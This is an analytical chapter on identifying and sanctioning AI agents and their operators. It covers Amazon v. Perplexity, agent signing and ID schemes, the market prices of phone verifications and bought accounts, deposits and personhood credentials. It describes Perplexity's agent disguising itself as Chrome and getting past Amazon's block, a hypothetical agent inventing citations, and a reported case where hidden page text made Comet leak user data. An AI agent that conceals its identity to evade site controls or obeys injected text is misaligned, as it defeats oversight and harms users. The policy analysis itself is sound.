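Anchor knew about its sanctions and continued, so memory alone isn't enough to deter an agent. A platform can remind a forgetful agent of its record at the start of each session, but it can't easily give the agent a reason to avoid more sanctions.

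The last row is more a general rule than a sanction, because it also applies to agents that have done nothing wrong. If the knowledge base rejected every article that cited a study it couldn't find, Finch couldn't publish an article citing an invented study from account 4127, 4391 or any later account. The same check would also reject an honest agent's article if it cited a real but obscure book.

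## Amazon v. Perplexity and the identification of operators

A ban on one of Dana's accounts applies to her next account only if someone links the two. A court order avoids this problem because it binds a named person or company, whichever account they use. Amazon sought such an order against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon's website for Perplexity's customers. The courts first had to decide whether Perplexity or its customers were using the website.

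### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy products. As Judge Smith (2026) describes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It shops from the user's own Amazon account.

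Account bans are unattractive to Amazon because closing a Comet user's account would lose Amazon a paying customer, while Perplexity would lose very little. An earlier Perplexity service had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer. Closing those accounts would have harmed Perplexity directly.

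Amazon therefore tried to block the agent and leave the accounts open, but it first had to recognise the agent. Browsers send websites a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser. Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome, and the string did not show when the Assistant was in control. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The update worked much like re-registration, except that it restored access for all of Comet's users at once. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after the block.

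Using Chrome's user-agent string is less unusual than Amazon made it sound. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers imitate the dominant one. Chrome's string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", and Vivaldi, another browser built on Chrome's code, mostly sends Chrome's string. That history explains why Comet identified itself as Chrome, but not why Perplexity would not signal when an agent was shopping, which was the information Amazon wanted.

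In his letter of 31 October 2025, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify the agent whenever it operated in the store, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November.

### The hacking claim

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the federal act, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

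On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports. She thought Amazon would probably succeed because Perplexity had entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and Amazon's staff had spent well over $5,000 worth of time detecting and blocking Comet. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

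On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The decision depended on the word "accesses". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Amazon sent each page to the user's computer, which then sent a screenshot to Perplexity. The act applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or an organisation. The judges considered the Assistant a tool and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help.

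Neither side had a precedent that fit the case. Amazon cited a case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. But the judges in that case assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. Perplexity cited a case about BrandTotal's browser extension, which recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. A trial court held that this wasn't access, but the extension only collected data, while the Assistant clicks and buys.

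The judges resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour partly because the act is mainly a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. On Amazon's reading, a shopper who used Comet might have been an accomplice to a crime. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that criminals could hijack it. But according to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks.

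Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court. It doesn't cover other kinds of claims, or a case where Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through the terms its users accept.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. It lost again on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves this, it may have the different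 facts on which the judges declined to rule. The lawsuit is back near its start, and no order requires Perplexity to keep Comet out of the store.

Contract law raises a new difficulty for Amazon, because a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers accepted its conditions when they opened their accounts. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them, or that it wrongfully caused customers to break them.

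### Should an agent have its user's access?

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari, Apple's browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone saying that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. The Assistant does more than Safari, but Perplexity argued that it has no intentions apart from the user's instructions, so a site that admits the user should also admit her tool. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in court, also argues that users operate the tool.

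Amazon replied that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user could not be the only one doing it. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's own computer. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would still object. This is a good reply to Amazon's test, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. The same post points out that a company could send its own commands through a customer's browser, unrelated to anything she asked for, and the traffic would still come from her computer.

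If an operator is anyone who can stop, change or replace an agent, Comet's operators are the user, who can stop it at any moment, and Perplexity, which can change how it behaves for everyone. A customer who tells Comet to order 500 fake reviews is the right target for a sanction, but Perplexity is the right target if an update makes Comet misread prices on every order. The Ninth Circuit's answer covers access under one law and doesn't have to apply to all such cases.

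An agent's right to access a platform also doesn't imply a right to conceal that it is an agent. Pattison and colleagues would normally let a person send an agent wherever she may go herself, but they also want the agent to identify itself. Amazon argues that shopping agents, like food-delivery apps, should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part. Many people could accept the first duty but not the second. For example, a shopper might be willing to tell Amazon that she uses an agent if Amazon couldn't block it just for ignoring advertisements.

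### What a court order can reach

Chesney's injunction would have been much harder to evade than a ban. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that it prohibited Perplexity from sending agents into the protected parts of Amazon's site. The injunction covered any Amazon account that Perplexity might open, use or take over to give its agents access. Perplexity also had to destroy data it had obtained and certify that it had. It could not have escaped the order by opening a new account, renaming the browser or switching to another model. A company that disobeys such an order risks fines for contempt of court, and the order also binds officers and employees who know of it.

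This works because Perplexity has an address, a chief executive, investors and money in the United States. The same is true of OpenAI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested capable models without adequate safeguards. The 3,700 names that OpenAI's agents used on DseWiki do not obstruct that lawsuit.

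An order would be less useful against Dana. The people who run the knowledge base have two email addresses and don't know who she is. In the United States they could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make her email provider hand over any identifying information it has, but she may have given the provider a false name and connected through somebody else's machine. If she lives abroad, a local court might refuse to enforce an American order, and she may own nothing in the United States that a court could seize. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh took care to stay anonymous, and Shambaugh would have faced the same obstacles if he had sued.

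Suing an operator is slow and expensive even when its identity is known. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, won an order four months later and lost it five months after that. A volunteer who runs a chemistry wiki can't spend that long in court over thirty edits.

### How an agent signs its requests

Most sites need a cheaper way to find out who runs an agent. They can't rely on the user-agent string, because anyone can put any name in it. Even if Perplexity had labelled its agent honestly, a dishonest operator could have copied the label and left Perplexity with the blame.

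*Web Bot Auth*, a method that engineers at the internet company Cloudflare put forward in 2025, replaces the label with a signature. It uses a pair of linked codes. The *private key* creates signatures and stays secret, while anyone can use the *public key* to check them. If Dana wanted Finch to sign its requests, the process would run as follows:

1. Dana creates the pair and publishes the public key in a standard place on her own website.
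2. Each time Finch contacts the knowledge base, its program signs the request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site Finch is contacting and the times between which the signature is valid.
3. Finch sends the signature with the request and states where to find the public key.
4. The knowledge base fetches the public key, checks that it matches the signature, and rejects a signature that has expired or that names another site.
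5. The knowledge base looks up its rule for Dana's website and admits, slows or refuses the request.

Dana never sends the private key to the knowledge base, as she would an API key. A thief who copied the knowledge base's entire database, as anyone could have done with Moltbook's, would find nothing that let him pose as Finch. Dana can also replace a stolen key and keep her record, because the record is tied to her website's address. This solves the problem of leaked keys in Johnson's protocol.

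A valid signature proves that someone with Dana's private key sent the request, but not that Finch's articles are accurate or that Dana read them. A basic signature also doesn't cover an article's text, so a moderator who wanted firm evidence of what Finch posted would need one that did.

### What a site can sanction

The site can now ban Dana's web address, which blocks every agent that signs under it, whatever account the agent uses. But she can register another address for little more than ten dollars a year. A signature identifies Dana's agents only for as long as she wants it to, so its main use is to let her build a good record and stop others from using it.

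Many operators don't run their own software. If an AI company hosts agents for 50,000 customers and signs all their requests with its own key, the signature identifies the company, not Dana. Banning the key would also shut out the other 49,999 customers. The site can instead report the offending request to the company, which can trace it to Dana's account and payment card. The company can then stop her agent, as OpenAI probably stopped its own on DseWiki, but this works only if the company is willing to act against a paying customer.

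Signing also fails if Dana simply stops. Finch can send Chrome's user-agent string and no signature, as Comet did. A site can't refuse every unsigned request, because people with ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. Whether operators sign, and whether a ban on a signed agent hurts, depends on how the site treats each group. The following daily values to an operator are illustrative:

| The site's policy | Value if the agent signs | Value if it poses as a person | Loss from a ban on the signed identity |
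|---|---|---|---|
| Block every agent that identifies itself | 0 | 8 | None, since nobody signs |
| Treat signed and unsigned visitors alike | 8 | 8 | 0 a day |
| Give signed agents more, and limit unsigned visitors | 10 | 3 | 7 a day |

Amazon's approach to Comet was close to the first policy. As Smith notes, an identifying string would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a strong commercial reason not to send one. Only the third policy makes a ban at all effective, but it also burdens human users. The site can limit a disguised agent only by slowing down everyone who looks the same, for example with more puzzles or lower request limits.

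### Who signs so far

By the end of 2025 several large companies supported Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, recognised that agent, Block's Goose, and agents from two companies that rent out browsers for automated use. Amazon's cloud division began offering signatures on a trial basis in October 2025, the month of Kaba's letter to Perplexity. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took up the Web Bot Auth drafts.

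Adoption is still far from widespread. In September 2026 Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, and Amazon complained that it didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had already stated that Muse can use such details without seeing them. Constantin reports that Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions they had accepted. Amazon could evidently recognise Muse without its cooperation, at least at first, as it had recognised Comet.

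### Attaching an agent to someone responsible

A signature leads to a web address, and three proposals would provide more information. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggest giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People who deal with the instance could use the ID to look up details such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company that deploys the system would issue the IDs. This suits an agent that a large company hosts, because the company can connect a thousand instances to one customer. But Finch runs on Dana's own server, so Dana would issue its IDs herself.

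*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) ties each agent to its user by extending the technology behind "sign in with Google" buttons. An identity provider, such as Google, confirms who the user is, and the user then signs a statement that a particular agent may act for her within stated limits. Finch would arrive with proof that Dana had allowed it to post articles but not to vote. If the knowledge base banned Dana, it could refuse any agent with a delegation from the same identity, even one that ran on a different model. She could return by opening a second account with the provider, unless the provider required proof that each customer is a distinct person.

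The most far-reaching proposal is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. It would register agents as legal objects and link each to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check each time the agent acted. The proposal responds to what they call the "legal attribution gap": existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to do something, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority.

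| Scheme | Who issues the identity | Who can revoke it | Can the operator get another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator, by publishing a key | The operator; a site can only refuse it | Yes, with another web address |
| Chan and colleagues | The company or person deploying the agent | In practice the deployer, who can stop the instance | Yes; each instance has its own, and only the deployer can link them |
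| South and colleagues | An identity provider identifies the user, who authorises the agent | The user can withdraw the authority; the provider can close the account | New agents, yes; a new user identity only if the provider allows it |
| AULA | An independent registry | The design includes a "legal kill switch"; control of the registry is an open question | New agents, yes, but each leads back to a legal person |

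Operators could get around AULA because a legal person can be a company. Dana could register Finch under one company, abandon that company after a ban and form another, as the owner of a phoenix company does. A registry could trace each company to its owners, but somebody would have to check who they are.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is limited by participants outside it. The threat of losing a registration doesn't deter an operator who never registers her agent, so they argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. A bank can do that because it already knows its customers, but an open wiki can't, because an unregistered agent, like an unsigned one, can present itself as a person.

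### What the law requires

Two well-known laws require AI to be disclosed to people, but not to websites. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Comet chats with its own user, who knows what it is, and otherwise clicks buttons on a page. Neither law requires it to identify itself to Amazon's servers as an agent, or to disclose its operator to anyone.

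Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on how to apply existing identity technology to agents. The request imposed no duties. As late as November, Blycha and colleagues wrote that no existing technical and legal system neatly assigned liability for agents across organisations. For now, the duty to identify an agent comes mostly from websites' own terms, as it does at Amazon.

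### Privacy, small developers and gatekeepers

If every user's agent had its own signature, any site could recognise that user on each visit, and two sites could compare records to learn where else she had been. A company could avoid this by signing for all its users with one key, but then a site could not ban an individual user. A better compromise is for the company to give each site a different code for the same user. The knowledge base could ban Dana's code without learning her name, and her codes on other sites would look unrelated. This is the masked ejection that Ford and Strauss described. The company would still know who Dana was and which sites her agent visited.

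Journalists and researchers have a particular reason to object. Many study platforms with automated tools that work through volunteers' accounts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explained in a brief in the Amazon case. If those tools had to identify themselves, a platform could block the people investigating it. Codes that hide the user's name don't help, because the platform would block the tool. Exemptions for research might help, though the platform should not decide who qualifies. For now, the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of the hacking law gives such tools some protection.

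Small developers can easily sign their agents' requests, but getting sites to trust the signatures is hard. A shop that receives signed requests from 5,000 unfamiliar addresses may admit the ten largest companies and refuse the rest, which would leave a student with a good agent worse off than if she had posed as a person. The shop could instead put unfamiliar signers on probation with low limits, so that the student could build a record. Dana would get the same low limits each time she bought a new address. AULA would be stricter for the student, who would need a registration and suitable legal terms before her agent could do anything.

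The objection about gatekeepers applies most clearly to Amazon, which sells its own AI agents and earns money from sponsored products that a shopping agent can ignore. Educated Guesswork warns that Amazon's reasoning has no clear limit. Under that reasoning, a site could ban ad blockers in its terms, refuse any browser that contains one, and sue the browser's maker for not announcing it. Cloudflare could also gain a lot of power if thousands of sites let it decide which signatures to trust.

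Amazon can reply that it has customers to protect. Researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that text hidden on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over a user's Perplexity account and email. A site that can identify agents could block one with a known fault until its maker repaired it. That is a reason to require identification and to allow temporary blocks based on evidence. It doesn't justify refusing a safe agent that skips advertisements. Pattison and colleagues' proportionality test would distinguish the two cases, but someone other than Amazon would have to apply it.

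## What a new account costs: phone numbers, deposits and proof of personhood

A new web address costs Dana about ten dollars a year, but many platforms ask only for a phone number. They text a code to that number and open an account for whoever enters the code. This should limit most people to one or two accounts, because they have only one or two numbers, but Dana can pay somebody else to receive the code.

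### The price of a phone check

The sellers run "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers. Researchers at Cambridge track their prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms. They identified 17 sellers, shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of these at a time. A program collects each seller's price and stock for every country and platform. According to its *Methodology*, the index gives more weight to prices at which sellers have more verifications in stock.

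The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country, across all platforms | Price | Platform, across all countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
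| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr and Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But those rules protect a platform only if a number's country of origin matters there. WhatsApp and Telegram show people's numbers, so a foreign one may look suspicious. On Facebook, an account registered with a Russian number can post about American elections, and few readers will notice where the number is from. Dana can therefore usually buy from whichever country is cheapest.

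By December 2025, an American phone number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to The Jerusalem Post. WhatsApp said it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Demand also affects prices, so a high price doesn't always mean a platform is strict. WhatsApp verifications cost 15% more on average in the 30 days before national elections.

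When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and reject. If Dana paid ten cents for every attempt, a working account would cost her 48 cents from the worse seller and 11 cents from the better one.

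She can also buy ready-made accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, compared prices in three markets. In 2025 an X account cost 1.3 euro cents on average, and an Instagram account cost 0.8. Moltbook's main barrier to re-registration was that each agent's owner needed a separate X account. At 1.3 cents each, accounts for 88 agents would cost €1.14.

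Cheap accounts may not last. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments and followers and identified the 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, X had removed 82% of those on its platform and TikTok had removed 4%. The average removal rate across seven platforms was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. But an operator on Moltbook needed her X account only long enough to post one verification message.

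### What ten cents deters

A ban deters an operator if she gains less from the violation than c + T(v − v₀), where c is the price of a new account and T(v − v₀) is what she loses during probation. If a platform has no probation and relies on a phone check that costs ten cents to pass, T is zero and a ban deters only violations worth less than ten cents. If moderators catch one violation in four, the limit falls to 2.5 cents.

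In the earlier example of a 30-day probation, the operator loses $240 without the phone check and $240.10 with it. Even at the Japanese price, she loses only $244.93. The check is slightly more effective against Sybil attacks, because Dana must pay for every account. Two hundred accounts would cost her $20 at ten cents each, or $986 at the Japanese price.

Still, unlike probation, a phone check costs offenders more than honest newcomers. A newcomer already has a phone, so her first account costs her almost nothing, while a banned operator has to find another number. But the difference is too small. To deter a violation worth $200 without any probation, a replacement number would have to cost 2,000 times as much as it does now.

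Governments could raise the price of a verification. The United Kingdom outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge researchers say their index can measure the effect. Between 2024 and 2025 the lowest price rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, but fell for X and VKontakte, a Russian social network.

### A deposit that honest operators get back

A platform can also set the price of a new account itself by asking for a deposit. The user pays when registering, gets the money back after closing the account in good standing, and forfeits it if moderators ban them for a serious violation.

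Suppose a violation is worth $200 to Dana and moderators catch one in four. The deposit has to exceed $800 to deter her, because a quarter of $800 is $200. Here is how a deposit of about that size compares with a fee, if money earns 5% a year:

| | Fee of $800 | Deposit of $800 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest operator who stays a year | Pays $800 | Loses $40 in interest |
| Offender who leaves for good after a ban | Loses nothing more | Loses $800 |
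| Operator who opens 200 accounts for a month and escapes detection | Pays $160,000 | Loses $667 in interest |

The deposit costs an honest operator a twentieth as much as the fee in her first year. It also deters an operator who was about to leave anyway, which neither a fee nor probation can do because she wouldn't have opened another account. But the deposit relies heavily on detection. An operator who hides her connection to 200 accounts gets all her deposits back, whereas she would have to pay a fee for each account.

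Dana could also close account 4127 and collect her deposit before anyone looked up Finch's studies. To prevent this, the platform would have to hold deposits for perhaps three months after an account closed, and honest operators would have to wait too. Some of them can't afford to. An operator who borrows $800 at 30% pays $240 a year in interest, and a student may not find a lender. Friedman and Resnick's objection that entry fees shut out poor players also applies to deposits, though less strongly.

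A platform that held the deposits, decided who forfeited them and kept the proceeds would profit from its own bans. An independent company could hold the deposits instead, or a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. But people would still have to judge each case, because a program can't check whether a study cited in one of Finch's articles exists. If the person who reports a violation receives the deposit, she has a reason to make false reports. If moderators wrongly take 1% of honest operators' deposits each year, the average honest operator loses another $8. At 5%, mistakes cost her as much as the lost interest.

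Maritime law uses a similar device. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* explains that shipowners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage. A deposit likewise gives a platform something to seize when it can't find the operator. The paper also describes what it considers an especially acute case, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running after its owner has died. Even then, the platform could seize the deposit, although there would be nobody left to sue.

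### ERC-8004 registers agents without a deposit

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, doesn't require a deposit to register an agent, even though blockchains make deposits easy to collect. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes one registry for agents' identities, another for ratings, and a third for independent checks of their work. A draft on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page contains three functions for registering an agent. They accept a link to a description of the agent and some optional details, but no deposit. Under the draft, separate validation schemes determine whether anyone should put money at risk and when to confiscate it.

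The live registries are also open to anyone who pays the network's transaction fee. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Share with a valid description and a declared service | Share owned by the top 1% of wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 58.5% |
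| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 12.1% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 54.9% |

Only about 12,000 of these identities, or 7%, advertised a service that another agent could use. One transaction on Ethereum created 182 of them at once. A second study, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026), also found many registrations but little activity behind them.

A deposit would discourage empty registrations, but it would also burden services that help other people register. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so concentrated ownership doesn't prove abuse. A deposit of $10 per identity would have required Nookplot to lock up nearly $70,000.

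*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, software, permissions and past behaviour. ERC-8004 reliably connects a number to a wallet, and Dana can create as many wallets as she likes. She can also sell the identity, because it is a transferable token. Unlike the sale of an API key, this sale would appear on the public record, so a careful customer could treat the agent as a newcomer from that day. But Dana could hide the sale by selling the wallet's secret key instead.

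Ratings are as cheap as identities, with a median submission cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but Dana can get around this by using a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced the first money sent to each reviewer's wallet and, depending on the blockchain, flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of a group with a common funding source. A common source doesn't prove a common operator, since one company may fund wallets for many customers. But at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain also came without evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

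Cheap ratings can harm innocent agents too. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The live registry accepts almost any number as a rating and can return a plain average, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring that agent's average down to zero. The standard warns users to choose which reviewers they count, but the services meant to identify trustworthy reviewers don't exist yet. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers put down a stake on their ratings, which they would lose after a successful dispute, though identities would still be free.

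### One pseudonym per person on each platform

A deposit makes a second account expensive. A *personhood credential*, a digital proof that its holder is a distinct real person, is meant to make it unobtainable. It develops Friedman and Resnick's idea of a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, with one visit to an issuer enough for every platform that accepts the credential. One possible design works like this:

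1. Dana visits an issuer, such as a government office or a company that scans irises. The issuer checks that she is a real person who has no credential yet.
2. Her phone generates a long secret number, s. The issuer signs it without seeing it, as in the envelope lined with carbon paper.
3. When Dana joins the knowledge base, her phone calculates a pseudonym P = H(s, name of the platform). H is a one-way function, which always gives the same result for the same input but doesn't let anyone work backwards to s.
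4. Her phone sends P with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This shows that P comes from a secret that the issuer signed, but reveals nothing about which one.
5. The knowledge base checks the proof, looks for P on its list of banned pseudonyms, and opens an account.

If moderators ban P and Dana applies again, her phone can only produce P again, because neither s nor the platform's name has changed. A new email address, phone number or language model doesn't get her a new pseudonym. She gets a different one on another wiki because that wiki has a different name. The two sites can't tell from their pseudonyms that they have the same member, and neither can the issuer, which never saw s.

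The knowledge base can therefore ban Dana without learning who she is, and it can trust newcomers immediately. An honest newcomer has to get the credential only once and then serves no probation anywhere. Milder penalties also become useful, because a warning would stay with Dana, whereas in Johnson's protocol she could escape it by changing API keys.

The same privacy limits how far a ban reaches. Dana can go from one wiki to the next and break the rules once on each. A group of wikis could prevent this by using one shared name in step 3, which would give her the same pseudonym on all of them. But they could then also link everything she did across them.

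### Several agents under one pseudonym

A personhood credential proves that a person is behind an account, but that person can still let an agent use it. A platform that accepts agents can formally allow this by letting Dana register Finch, along with a proofreader and a link repairer, under her pseudonym, each with its own API key. The platform can then set limits for Dana as a whole. However many agents she runs, she might get five new articles a week and one vote on each decision instead of two hundred.

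The moderators can also choose how much of what Dana runs to restrict:

| Sanction | Finch | Dana's other agents | New agents from Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Finch's key only | Stops | Continue | Start with full rights |
| Ban Finch's key and restrict Dana | Stops | Continue | Start on probation |
| Ban Dana's pseudonym | Stops | Stop | Cannot register |

If the moderators ban only Finch's key, Dana can register the same software again as a new agent. For a first serious violation, the best response seems to be to restrict Dana as well, so that her new agents start on probation. She may not have noticed what Finch was doing, and probation gives her a chance to fix the problem while limiting the harm if she doesn't. If her next agent also invents studies, she has either ignored the problem or intended it, and the moderators would have good reason to ban her pseudonym.

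Companies don't fit this scheme well. A firm with 40 employees could register an agent under each employee's pseudonym in turn and keep operating after 39 bans. An employee whose pseudonym was banned because of the firm's agent would still be shut out after she changed jobs. Registering agents under the company as a legal entity suits firms better, but a platform that accepted both kinds of registration would let Dana use a pseudonym or a company, whichever was easier to replace.

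To be sanctioned, an agent needs what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls "addressability", which means others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. An agent under Dana's pseudonym meets the first two conditions on that one platform. Whether it meets the third depends on Dana, since she is the one who loses something when the agent breaks a rule.

### Rented and lost credentials, and people without one

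Dana can't create a second credential for herself, but she may be able to use someone else's. People already sell accounts that have passed identity checks. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language site that sells TikTok accounts in bulk and advertises some as having passed China's real-name check.

If people rent out their credentials for $20 each, a new account costs $20. Dana would then pay $4,000 for two hundred votes, instead of $20 with phone checks at ten cents each. The higher price would stop some attacks, but not one worth $10,000 to the attacker.

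The scheme's privacy helps keep the rent low, because someone who never uses the knowledge base loses nothing if Dana gets her banned there. Her pseudonyms on other sites are unaffected. An issuer could make renting harder by requiring a face or iris scan whenever someone opens an account, but then every honest user would have to be scanned too, and some people might still accept payment to take the scan for a renter.

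Lost phones raise a harder problem. Suppose Dana loses her phone and, with it, her secret s. If the issuer signs a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym on every platform, with no bans, and she can report another lost phone after the next ban. If the issuer instead keeps a copy of s, it can restore her old pseudonyms, but it can also use them to find out what she does on every site. A compromise is to allow one replacement a year, so that people could escape their bans at most once a year. An honest person who lost two phones in a year would have to wait for the second replacement. Even after the first loss, she would have to start again on every platform unless she had kept an encrypted backup of s.

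Accepting several issuers creates a similar gap. If a platform accepts credentials from ten countries, a person with two passports may be able to get two pseudonyms. Accepting only one issuer excludes everyone that issuer can't or won't serve. A refugee may have no documents, some people have no smartphone, and a government could refuse credentials to its critics. A credential requirement burdens these people more than 30 days of probation would, because it doesn't end. A platform could let them in under the old rules, with tight limits and a probation period. Dana could also open an account this way, but she would gain no more from it than she does from a new account today.

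### When the ban is a mistake

When new accounts are easy to get, an operator whom moderators ban by mistake can do what Dana did and register again. Mistaken bans become much more serious once a platform prevents this.

Wrongly flagging a user can have serious consequences. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google disabled the entire account of a developer called Noah while he was trying to use Antigravity, its coding agent. The notice said that the account appeared to belong to a group of accounts that someone had used to break the rules, possibly with a bot. Google's software had flagged something like a Sybil attack. In fact, Noah had left the account unused for a while and then activated a free trial on it.

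Google restored the account within a day. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said that AI use had nothing to do with it. But millions of people had seen Noah's post, and someone at Google DeepMind had promised to help. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form.

The case alarmed developers because people also keep their email and photos in a Google account and need it to reset passwords elsewhere. Another developer said a freeze on his Google Payments account had stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. Some developers suggested opening a throwaway Google account before trying a new Gemini model. That is a sensible precaution against an overly broad penalty, but it leads honest people to use disposable accounts, which makes them harder to tell from operators like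 Dana.

Google responded by narrowing its penalties. It said that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, it normally gives a warning first and then disables only that service. On 1 December it added this limit to Antigravity's terms, along with a way to appeal. It also promised to let more people unlock suspended accounts with a code sent by text message. Dana can pass a phone check at registration by buying a new number for ten cents. The check is more useful for unlocking an account, provided that the code goes to a number the owner gave earlier, because a thief would need access to that number.

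Meta's users have had less success with appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, rejected her appeal after a week, and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney lost her organisation's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over the accounts. She sent identity documents but recovered the accounts only when the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

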